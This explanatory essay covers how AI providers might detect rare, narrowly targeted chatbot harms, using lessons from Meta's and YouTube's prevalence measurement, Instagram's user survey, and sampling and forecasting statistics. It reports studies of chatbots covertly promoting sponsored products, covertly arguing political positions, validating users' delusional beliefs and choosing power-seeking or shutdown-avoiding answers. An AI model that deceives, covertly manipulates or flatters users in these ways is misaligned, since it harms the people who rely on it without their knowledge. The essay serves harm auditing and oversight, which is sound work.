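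MagicSchool's own evaluators raised many false alarms. The team used a second model to re-examine 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations, and it disagreed with 94% of them. On 2,482 invented test cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct. The team then rewrote many of the evaluators' instructions, chose a suitable judge model for each evaluator, and had many of them repeat each judgement up to five times, counting a failure only if every repeat agreed. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags were correct.

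A second check can remove many false alarms. If another classifier with the same error rates checked the 100,180 flags in the example, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 162 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, which a small team could read in a day. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both classifiers process the same text, but better models and repeated checks could still make the number of false alarms manageable.

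The 90% detection rate is harder to defend. It holds only if someone has anticipated the harm and the text reveals it, and neither was true of the boiler answers. Steps that reduce false alarms can also make subtle harm easier to miss. Some of MagicSchool's new instructions let an answer pass if the violation is a judgement call or the fault doesn't dominate the answer, so one false sentence in an otherwise helpful answer could get through. The evaluators still caught all 570 cases in a set of severe failures, but Rohlfs and colleagues had designed those failures to be unambiguous and dropped the borderline ones.

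### Victims would complain

When a chatbot refuses to answer or inserts a political rant into a recipe, users notice without an auditor's help, and they complain. The person affected by covert harm is best placed to report it but has no reason to, because they can't see that anything has gone wrong.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so, 40.7% chose one, and only 14.6% of that group reported noticing any bias. The researchers offered people a dollar in place of their book both before and after telling them which books were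 sponsored. In the group with the covert chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points after they were told.

Someone who has lost money may look harder for the cause than someone who has chosen a free book, but even people with more at stake don't always notice the harm. Sharma and colleagues found a group of about fifty cases in which users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs that Claude had validated, such as elaborate conspiracy theories. Some had ended relationships or lost money. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual, so a provider that relied on ratings would have been reassured.

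Another group of users did express regret after sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Some told Claude soon afterwards that they should have trusted their own intuition. A provider could look for such remarks, even though they aren't formal complaints, but it would still miss everyone who never returned to the chat. Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of actual harm as a lower bound partly for this reason.

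### Only a few people get hurt

If 200 people each lose £300, the total loss is £60,000. Spread across all 10 million users, the same loss would be 0.6 pence each, which nobody would notice. The first outcome is worse even though the totals are equal, because losing £300 can leave a poor household without heating. The number of victims is also a poor guide to harm unless we know how much each of them lost.

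In a product that hundreds of millions of people use, individual users can suffer severe harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Of the users' messages, about 15.5% showed delusional thinking and 69 expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers found many of the participants through a support group and others through news stories, so the figures don't show how common such cases are. The logs alone also can't prove how much of the harm the chatbots caused.

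The best evidence for the objection comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) in one group, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

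Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

The covert argument had little measured effect partly because it seldom came up. The chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to the app to encourage talk about the economy. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a full conversation.

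Covertly arguing with 200 people in this way would change about two people's minds, so a provider that missed it would miss very little harm. Doing the same to all 10 million users might change 100,000 minds, but broad monitors are much more likely to detect a campaign of that size.

The result applies less well when the user raises the subject. The tenants asked who paid for the repair and acted on the answer. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media and told the chatbot to present it favourably to half of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert arguments about basic income did, though on a different issue. Salvi and colleagues' shoppers had also come for help with the choice the chatbot was steering.

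The 1-point figure is an average, so a large change in a few participants would hardly affect it. The researchers compared several subgroups, but they could only compare those they had thought of. People who had received the covert arguments rated the chatbot about 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale, and the researchers could detect this difference only by comparing many of them with people who had used the ordinary version. No satisfaction survey would detect the same increase in suspicion among 200 people in 10 million.

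Faults that each harm only a few people can also add up. If a thousand faults each harm a different 200 people in a week, together they harm 200,000 people, or 2% of the chatbot's users. If all these cases fell into one category, the provider would measure 2,000 harmful conversations per million and could hardly overlook them. But one fault may concern old leases and another a drug that interacts badly with grapefruit, and each adds only 2 per million to its category. Nobody seems to have established, even roughly, how many such faults a real chatbot has.

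## What social platforms learned about low-volume abuse

Social platforms have spent years estimating how much harmful material gets past their checks. The main figures they publish are well below 1% of views, yet surveys of their own users suggest that bad experiences are common, especially among teenagers. Both can be accurate, because the surveys count people rather than views.

### How Meta and YouTube count

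Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the prevalence of several types of rule-breaking content. It defines prevalence as a share of views:

prevalence = estimated views of rule-breaking content / estimated views of all content

Meta's *Prevalence* describes how reviewers label a sample of views. Meta records a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so a post that a million people see counts a million times. The reviewers check the whole post, even if the viewer saw only part of it. Sometimes two people label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides.

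In the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram.

YouTube calls its version the Violative View Rate. The company samples views of videos, sends the videos to reviewers and publishes a single rate for all its rules except the one on spam. Google's *Transparency Report* puts the rate at 0.08–0.09% for the last quarter of 2024, down from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* describes it as the company's main measure of its work on harmful content.

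Meta has good reason to prefer prevalence to the share of removed content that its own systems found before anyone reported it, which can make a platform look better than it is. For hate speech, that share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). But a platform could remove very little hate speech, find 97% of that itself, and leave the rest online. Prevalence includes what the platform missed, if it turns up in the sample and a reviewer recognises it.

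Measuring small percentages takes a lot of labelling. If Meta sampled views purely at random, a range as narrow as 0.07–0.08% would require roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million labelled views, depending on how it rounds its figures. For some violations, Meta reduces the work by sampling more heavily where it expects to find them, such as in Groups.

For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, and gives the example of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. Reviewers could justify that limit by labelling 7,500 random views and finding no propaganda, since the 95% upper limit for a sample with no violations is about 3 divided by the sample size. A true rate just under the limit would still mean almost 400,000 views of propaganda in every billion. The chatbot fault in the earlier example, which harmed 200 people, affected 2 conversations per million, a rate 200 times lower than the limit.

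The figures can also change when users' experience has not. Instagram's rate for nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its rules on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Meta has started using AI to help measure prevalence, so its next figures may not be strictly comparable with the old ones.

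### What the percentage leaves out

Meta's measure treats a type of content as harmful in proportion to how often people view it. Like a chatbot's overall harm rate, it therefore doesn't account for severity.

Prevalence also doesn't show who sees the content. Suppose 10,000 people each view 1,000 posts in a week, and 0.08% of those views, or 8,000, are of posts that break a rule. Prevalence is 0.08% however those 8,000 views are distributed. If they are spread at random, about 5,500 people see at least one such post, and most of those see only one or two. If they all go to 80 people, each sees 100, a tenth of the posts they view, and the other 9,920 people see none.

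An internal Meta study suggests that exposure on Instagram is uneven in this way. According to a Reuters account in The Express Tribune, *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta*, teenagers who said that Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw more than three times as much "eating disorder adjacent content" as those who did not. The study can't show whether the posts made them feel worse or whether Instagram showed more of these posts to teenagers who already felt bad. Either way, the average teenager's feed would poorly represent what these teenagers saw. Instagram doesn't ban this material, so the prevalence figures exclude it, although Meta's researchers noted that parents, teenagers and outside experts considered it potentially harmful.

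A platform could count the people who see harmful content in addition to counting views. Meta already does something similar for fake accounts by estimating the share of active accounts that are fake, whether or not anyone sees them.

Meta's measure also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, which is a larger omission. It covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that produce more than 90% of views, but those parts may account for a smaller share of the harm. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in a deposition that users sent most sexually explicit images to each other in private messages, and that Meta must consider users' privacy when reviewing them, according to Reuters' *UPDATE 1-Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram* (2026).

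Meta's figures on its own enforcement mistakes show how much an error rate depends on the total used to calculate it. In the first half of 2026, Meta's "enforcement precision" on Facebook averaged around 91%, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was a mistake. For a quarter of 2025, Meta reported its mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people had posted on Facebook and Instagram. The second figure is much lower mainly because most of the posts in its total were ones Meta never tried to remove.

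### The Instagram survey

Arturo Bejar led the engineering work on user safety at Facebook until 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his teenage daughter and her friends repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances there and on other social media. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving such advances in the previous seven days.

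The figure comes from a survey that Instagram's researchers ran in the summer of 2021, named BEEF after their "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework". The Record, a news site, puts its size at about 238,000 users. Internal slides from Meta (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, show how it worked:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of users and asked each person about five problems, chosen at random from a list of 22.
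2. For each problem, the person could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, that it had happened earlier, or that it had not happened.
3. If any had happened in the last seven days, the survey picked one of them and asked where on Instagram it had happened, how often, who was responsible and what the person had done about it.
4. The last question asked the person's age.

Of the people who had received unwanted advances, 68.6% said at least some had come through direct messages, which Meta's prevalence figure excludes. The sender was a stranger in 93.8% of cases and someone the recipient knew offline in 2.1%. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the previous week because of other people's posts.

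That week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. This figure covers more than abuse, because the 22 problems in the survey included seeing too many ads, having trouble posting a picture and finding that the app had frozen. The share of users who had any of the 22 problems must be higher, since nobody answered questions about more than five.

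Bejar used a nearly identical figure in a 2021 email to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other leaders. He wrote that 51% of users had a negative experience each week, that 1% of those users reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it removed. Of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience in a week, 51 would report it, and about one would get the content removed. If the 51% includes frozen apps and excessive advertising, the reporting rate for actual abuse is probably higher than 1%, because few people would report a post when their app freezes. Even so, a company that relied on reports would have missed most of what the survey found.

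Some of the survey's early figures were too high. The research team first estimated that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances, and later reduced this to 13%. Its first estimate for bullying in the same age group was 21.8%, but the slides give 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls.

### Can users' answers be trusted?

Meta disputes the value of such surveys. In a March 2025 deposition, Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). When a court filing revealed that 19% of 13- to 15-year-olds had reported seeing unwanted nudity, a Meta spokesperson pointed out that the figure came from users' answers, not a review of posts.

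Self-reports have weaknesses. People may misremember when something happened, and those with a complaint may be more eager to answer. Only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey and gave their age, so the figures for each age group leave out nearly a third of them. Nobody checked the ages they gave.

Reviewing posts would not solve these problems, though, because it can't measure unwanted advances in messages that reviewers don't read, and whether an advance is unwanted depends on the recipient. Bejar's team at Facebook looked at the experiences that teenagers had flagged as most intense, and in half of them the content seemed harmless to the staff. Well over 90% of the problems that people reported broke no company rule. These are Bejar's recollections of internal work that ended in 2015, but they fit the evidence from AI chat that the same text can look safe or unsafe depending on what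 the reader knows about the recipient.

Meta's researchers also relied on users' answers to test their own work. They surveyed people using the normal version of Instagram and a "holdout" group that had not received one team's recent changes. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. People with the normal version reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worries about data privacy. If both groups misremember or exaggerate equally, the comparison can still show whether a change helped, even when the rates themselves are wrong.

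The survey and the prevalence figures also conflict less than they seem to, because 0.1% of views and 19% of young teenagers could describe the same app. Suppose one view in a thousand shows content that breaks the nudity rule, which is close to Instagram's rate in late 2025. If these views were spread at random, someone who looked at 210 posts in a week would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one. The two figures still aren't directly comparable, because the survey also covered private messages, as well as images that users disliked but the rules allowed.

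The dispute reached a federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Bejar testified that Meta's internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company publicly acknowledged, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The trial ended in its second week without a verdict. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states.

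The settlement provides for audits, but the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Bejar told the publication that harm "must be independently measured" and that the measurements must capture what young people experience. If the reports stay confidential, parents and researchers still won't be able to compare Meta's published rates with an independent count.

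### How small operations come to light

Platforms find a lot of abuse without estimating how common it is. They use automatic detection, reports from users and outside organisations, links between accounts, and records of material already identified as abusive.

Software is the first to flag most of the videos that YouTube removes. One quarter's figures in Google's *Transparency Report*, available in March 2025, list 9,126,392 removed videos that software flagged first, 266,797 that users flagged first (under 3%) and 63,797 that organisations flagged first. Each video counts only towards whoever flagged it first, so the figures don't show how many videos users would have caught without the software. They also exclude videos that nobody flagged and flagged videos that YouTube decided to keep.

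The organisations include non-governmental groups in YouTube's Priority Flagger programme. These groups can pass on what they learn from the people they work with, some of whom would never contact YouTube themselves. If a harm affects a few hundred people with the same illness or immigration status, a charity that already talks to them may be the first to hear of it.

Platforms can make users' reports more useful. Before 2015, Bejar's team built a tool that asked teenagers what was happening, how they felt and how strongly, in words the team had tested with teenagers. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 11% completed the questions in an early version about bullying and harassment. A later version had more steps but covered more kinds of problem, and 82% completed it. Bejar describes no controlled comparison, and a completed form doesn't mean that anyone caught an abuser. Still, the increase suggests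 that people report so little partly because of what the form asks. In 2023, he could find no way for a minor on Instagram to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances.

Instead of reporting a bad experience, people in the Instagram survey most often blocked or muted the account. The next most common response was to close the app. Either could be a useful signal. If forty people who don't know each other block the same new account within an hour of its first message, an investigator has a reason to look at it, even if none of them has filed a report.

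Covert political campaigns can be hard to spot from single posts, because the posts may express ordinary opinions. Meta describes an Iranian network that began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025. Some accounts posed as creators, such as fictitious political scientists, and others amplified their posts. The accounts criticised Israel and US foreign policy, as many real people do. They hid who ran them and how they worked together, so an investigator had to look beyond the text of any one post. Meta removed the network in the last quarter of the year, before it had built a genuine audience.

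Investigators can also trace accounts to the organisation behind them. A scammer may deal with one victim at a time, and each conversation may look like a friendship or an investment tip. Once investigators connect an account to a scam centre, they can remove it without waiting for each victim to realise they have been scammed. In 2025, Meta removed 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

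Companies can most easily work together to recognise images that have already been identified as child sexual abuse. Software converts an image into a short code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images, so a company can recognise an image that was first found elsewhere. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, in the first half of 2026. According to Anthropic, 12,614 of them came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier designed to detect new images. Only 193 came under a heading that includes grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a child.

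Meta's reports have a different mix. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, and more than 660,000 of them, about a quarter, concerned inappropriate interactions with children. Adults can contact children on Instagram but not through Claude, so this difference doesn't show that Anthropic misses more, only how much of its reporting depends on images that somebody had already identified. A copied image keeps its fingerprint, but a language model usually words its answer differently each time.

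Anthropic also publishes threat intelligence reports about attack patterns and the people who misuse its models. This kind of investigation is well suited to catching the fraudster from the earlier example, who runs copies of a fake bank helpdesk under different accounts. Because the copies share a script, an investigator who finds one can search for the rest.

### What carries over to AI chat

An AI provider can estimate prevalence as Meta does, but by labelling a sample of answers instead of a sample of views. Sampling helps a platform more, because a harmful post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view, and removing it prevents all its future views. Most chatbot answers have one reader, so no single harmful answer is especially likely to be sampled, and deleting one doesn't protect the next person who asks. The provider or operator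 has to find what the harmful answers have in common, such as the paragraph about boilers in the system prompt.

AI providers have better access to private conversations than social platforms do. They already run classifiers on private chats, while Meta leaves private messages out of its prevalence figures. If Instagram's main problem was that nobody measured what happened in direct messages, an AI provider is better placed to avoid it. But access is not enough when the text looks harmless, as it did to Bejar's staff in half of the worst cases.

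The lack of bystanders is harder to make up for. Anyone who sees a public post can report it, including a journalist, a rival or a neighbour who knows it's false. A direct message has no such audience, but the girl who receives an unwanted advance from a stranger at least knows it's unwanted. The forty tenants didn't know anything was wrong. If very few Instagram users report experiences they know are bad, a provider should expect even fewer reports of harm that its users haven't noticed.

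A survey can partly replace the missing witnesses, but only if the harm is common enough. Unwanted advances on Instagram did not show up in the prevalence figures, yet they affected about one young teenager in eight every week, so any reasonably large survey of teenagers would have found them. The chatbot fault harmed only 200 of 10 million users, so a random survey of 238,000 users would reach about five of those harmed. If it asked each person about five of 22 problems, as Instagram's did, only about one of the five would get the relevant question.

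An operator can ask a much smaller group, and it can ask about events that people remember even if they don't know anything went wrong. The housing association could ask all nine thousand households whether they had paid for a boiler repair in the past year or gone without one because of the cost. Tenants wouldn't need to judge whether the assistant's answer was correct. Since the association is supposed to pay for these repairs, every "yes" would be worth checking, and a cluster in one building would lead it to the old lease.

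## Sampling logs to find rare outputs

The housing association could survey its tenants because it knew who they were and what they should have paid. A provider with 10 million users rarely knows either, but it has their conversations for as long as it stores them. The number of conversations someone must read to find a rare harm depends on how the auditor selects them.

### Reading at random

The simplest choice is a uniform random sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection. Let *p* be the share of all conversations that are harmful. One random conversation is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* conversations in a sample are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful conversation, the auditor has to bring that probability down to 5%:

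(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small.

In the running example, 200 of the chatbot's 100 million weekly conversations are harmful. That makes *p* 2 per million, so the auditor needs to sample 1.5 million conversations. A sample of 250,000 would contain 0.5 harmful conversations on average and have about a 39% chance of containing at least one.

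A language model can read 1.5 million conversations, which no team of people would do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, that processes over a million items a day. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, using a GPT-5 model as the grader. Cost therefore no longer rules out a sample of this size, but false alarms still might. The classifier in the earlier example would flag about 1,500 harmless conversations along with about three real cases.

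A single harmful conversation also looks like an accident. An auditor needs a sample of about 3.15 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least three harmful ones, and more than 7 million to estimate their rate to within 50%. All of these figures assume that the reader recognises every harmful conversation. A reader who recognises half of them needs twice as many conversations.

If the sample contains no harmful conversations, the same rule gives the upper limit of 3/*n* used earlier for terrorist propaganda. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of 3" when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that it also applies to subgroups such as age bands. The limit for a subgroup is much looser. Only about 3,000 of the 1.5 million sampled conversations would come from any given 20,000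 users, so finding no harmful ones among them would put the upper limit for those users at 1 in 1,000, 500 times the overall limit.

### Sampling groups separately

*Stratified sampling* means dividing traffic into groups and sampling each separately, so that small groups get enough samples. Suppose all 200 victims belong to a known group of 20,000 users, such as people who use the chatbot in one minority language. The group has 200,000 conversations a week, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. By the 3/*p* rule, the auditor needs to sample about 3,000 conversations from this group.

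The auditor can still estimate the overall rate by giving each group its proper weight:

overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of traffic × harm rate in the group's sample)

If three of the 3,000 conversations are harmful and the auditor finds nothing elsewhere, the estimate is 0.2% × 0.1%, or 2 harmful conversations per million. Without the weights, the auditor would overestimate the overall rate because one group was sampled so heavily.

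Meta samples this way to get a better estimate for the whole platform, but an auditor looking for narrowly targeted outputs cares more about the rate in each group. A provider could divide its API traffic by system prompt and read a few exchanges under each, so that a business with fifty customers gets the same attention as one with five million. The housing association could divide the boiler questions by building. Every answer in the old building is wrong, so reading one from each building would be enough to find the problem, as long as the reader could check the answers against the leases.

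Sampling by group reduces the reading only if the auditor knows which group to sample. Ten million users make 500 groups of 20,000. An auditor who doesn't know which group is affected and reads 3,000 conversations from each will read 1.5 million in total, exactly what the random sample required. Dividing users by country doesn't reduce the reading either if the victims have a medicine in common, because each country's rate will be close to 2 per million.

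### Letting a score choose

Importance sampling replaces fixed groups with a different chance of selection for each conversation. A program gives every conversation a rough risk score, and the auditor draws high-scoring ones more often, then corrects for having done so. Let *N* be the number of conversations, *d* the probability of picking a given conversation on each draw, and *h* equal 1 if the conversation is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After *n* draws:

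estimated rate = (1 / *n*) × sum of *h* × (1 / *N*) / *d*

The conversation's weight is (1 / *N*) / *d*, where 1 / *N* is its chance of selection in a uniform sample and *d* is its chance in this one. A conversation that the auditor was 50 times more likely to pick than in a uniform sample therefore counts for a fiftieth as much.

Suppose the score puts 1 million of the 100 million conversations in a "risky" pile, and that pile contains 160 of the 200 harmful ones. The auditor reads 37,500 conversations, half from the pile and half from the rest. The risky half will contain three harmful conversations on average, as many as the random sample of 1.5 million, with a fortieth of the reading. Each of those three represents about 53 in the full traffic, so the usual estimate is around 160 harmful conversations.

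The auditor would find one of the other 40, which are in the low-risk half, in fewer than 1% of such samples. Each case found there stands for about 5,280, so the estimate would then jump from 160 to more than 5,000. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these jumps bring the average over many repetitions to exactly 200. But almost every sample gives an estimate that is either a little low or far too high.

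Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for more than a year. It draws each post with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant keeps every post eligible for sampling, including those the risk model rates as safe. In three policy areas, this method raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues don't publish the actual rates, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations were.

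Dobi and colleagues' simulation with invented posts helps show how strongly an auditor can favor high-risk posts when sampling. In the simulation, 0.5% of posts broke a rule, which is 2,500 times the rate in the chatbot example. Weighting by the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Squaring the score before weighting narrowed it by a further 15%, but a few heavily weighted posts dominated the result, which cut the effective sample size to 8% of the nominal size. Raising the score to the fourth power made the margin almost three times as wide as it was with the plain score. Dobi and colleagues recommend the weakest weighting that finds enough violations.

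The correction also fails if reviewers don't finish their sample. Reviewers who start with the highest scores and run out of time leave mostly low-scoring items unlabelled. In that case, Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) recommends post-stratification, which means grouping the labelled items by score and weighting each group by its share of real traffic. This removes the bias if, among items with the same score, the harmful ones are no more likely to go unreviewed than the harmless ones.

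### Sampling whole users

Some harms show up only across several conversations. A chatbot might agree on Monday that a man's tablets make him foggy, on Thursday that his doctor seems dismissive, and a week later that he knows his own body best. Each answer is defensible, but by the end he has stopped taking the tablets. A sample of single conversations would not reveal this, however large it was, so the auditor has to sample users at random and read everything each of them received.

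The 200 victims are 20 in every million users, so by the 3/*p* rule the auditor needs to sample 150,000 users. At ten conversations each, that is 1.5 million conversations, the same number as when sampling single conversations, because each victim has only one harmful conversation. If all ten of a victim's conversations were recognisably harmful, a random sample of 150,000 single conversations would be enough. Whole-user sampling would still need 1.5 million, since the auditor would read all ten of a victim's conversations when one was enough to find the harm.

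OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. An auditor would need to sample 2,000 users or 10,000 messages to be 95% sure of including at least one case. If users send more than five messages a week on average, finding a case takes less reading with single messages than with each sampled user's full week, though single messages are a poor way to judge whether the attachment is getting worse.

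On the API, reviewing logs by user works only if the operator sends user identifiers, and deleting logs within 30 days would cut short the record of any harm that takes months to develop. Pinterest has not yet solved the equivalent problem of counting the people who see rule-breaking posts. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users and then some of what each one saw, but they leave the details to future work. Reading only part of each user's history would save effort, but it could break up the sequence of outputs that reveals the harm.

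### What a wrong guess costs

To do better than random sampling, the auditor has to guess which groups or signals matter. The model that learned to exploit users who liked red shows how bad those guesses can be, since nobody would think to divide users by favourite colour. Risk scores from a provider's existing classifiers wouldn't help find the wrong boiler answers either, because those answers would probably have some of the lowest scores in the log.

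A wrong guess needn't do much damage, though. Suppose all 200 harmful conversations look safe, so none is in the risky pile. An auditor who splits 37,500 readings evenly between the two piles then has about a 3.7% chance of finding a case, against 7.2% for a random sample of the same size. An auditor who reads only the risky pile has no chance of finding one, and no way of noticing the mistake. It therefore seems sensible to choose part of every sample purely at random, even though that part will rarely contain a harmful conversation.

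A provider could also ask people who already deal with small groups, such as tenants' advisers and pharmacists, which groups to sample.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An auditor can try to learn more from each conversation instead of reading more of them. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a query's chance of producing a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They estimate it either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs.

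This gives the auditor a number for each query even when no answer has been harmful. The method then works in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *P* of each query in a test set of a few hundred or a thousand.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *P*), which rises as *P* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
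4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the far end of the distribution has a standard shape called a Gumbel tail, which appears as a straight line on this scale.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then have a probability of about 1.7%, far higher than any query in the test.

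Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries, then checked them against up to 90,000 others. Their forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method did so in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

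Another test is closer to how operators use models. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, and asked each assistant multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The questions were synthetic, and a model that chooses a misaligned answer on a multiple-choice question may not behave that way in open conversation.

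No test went beyond a thousand times as many queries as the forecast started from. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of queries, but nobody could check that in advance.

For a narrowly targeted output, the choice of test queries matters more than their number. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails. If the auditor builds the test set from consumer chats, it will contain no queries from the housing association's tenants, and the ten highest scores will reflect risks to other people.

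Drawing the test queries from all of the traffic would not solve the problem either. The 200 victims account for 2,000 of the 100 million conversations, so a test set of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including any of theirs. The forecast could still be accurate if the victims' queries were slightly riskier versions of everyone else's. But a model that has learned to treat some people differently may jump from one kind of answer to another, as the therapy chatbot did when the researchers changed one description in the restaurant owner's profile. A trend line fitted only to queries on the safe side of that jump would not reveal it.

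### Newer estimates of rare failures

Two methods from 2026 apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of to its logs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing that checking one answer per request can miss harmful outputs. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% had produced a harmful answer at least once.

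To avoid sending every request 10,000 times, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common. They then weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the altered model's. This is importance sampling again, applied to answers instead of conversations. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

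*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rare failure rates using the difference between a model before and after safety training. The researchers move the model backwards along that difference, past its original state, until the failure is common enough to count. They use the probabilities of the failed answers to estimate how steeply the failure rate is changing, then follow that slope back to the safety-trained model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of directly measured rates. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

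Both methods need a definition of the failure and access to the model's inner workings or exact word probabilities. They estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt but can't identify which group is affected, so they are useful only once an auditor suspects a group and can write a prompt as one of its members would.

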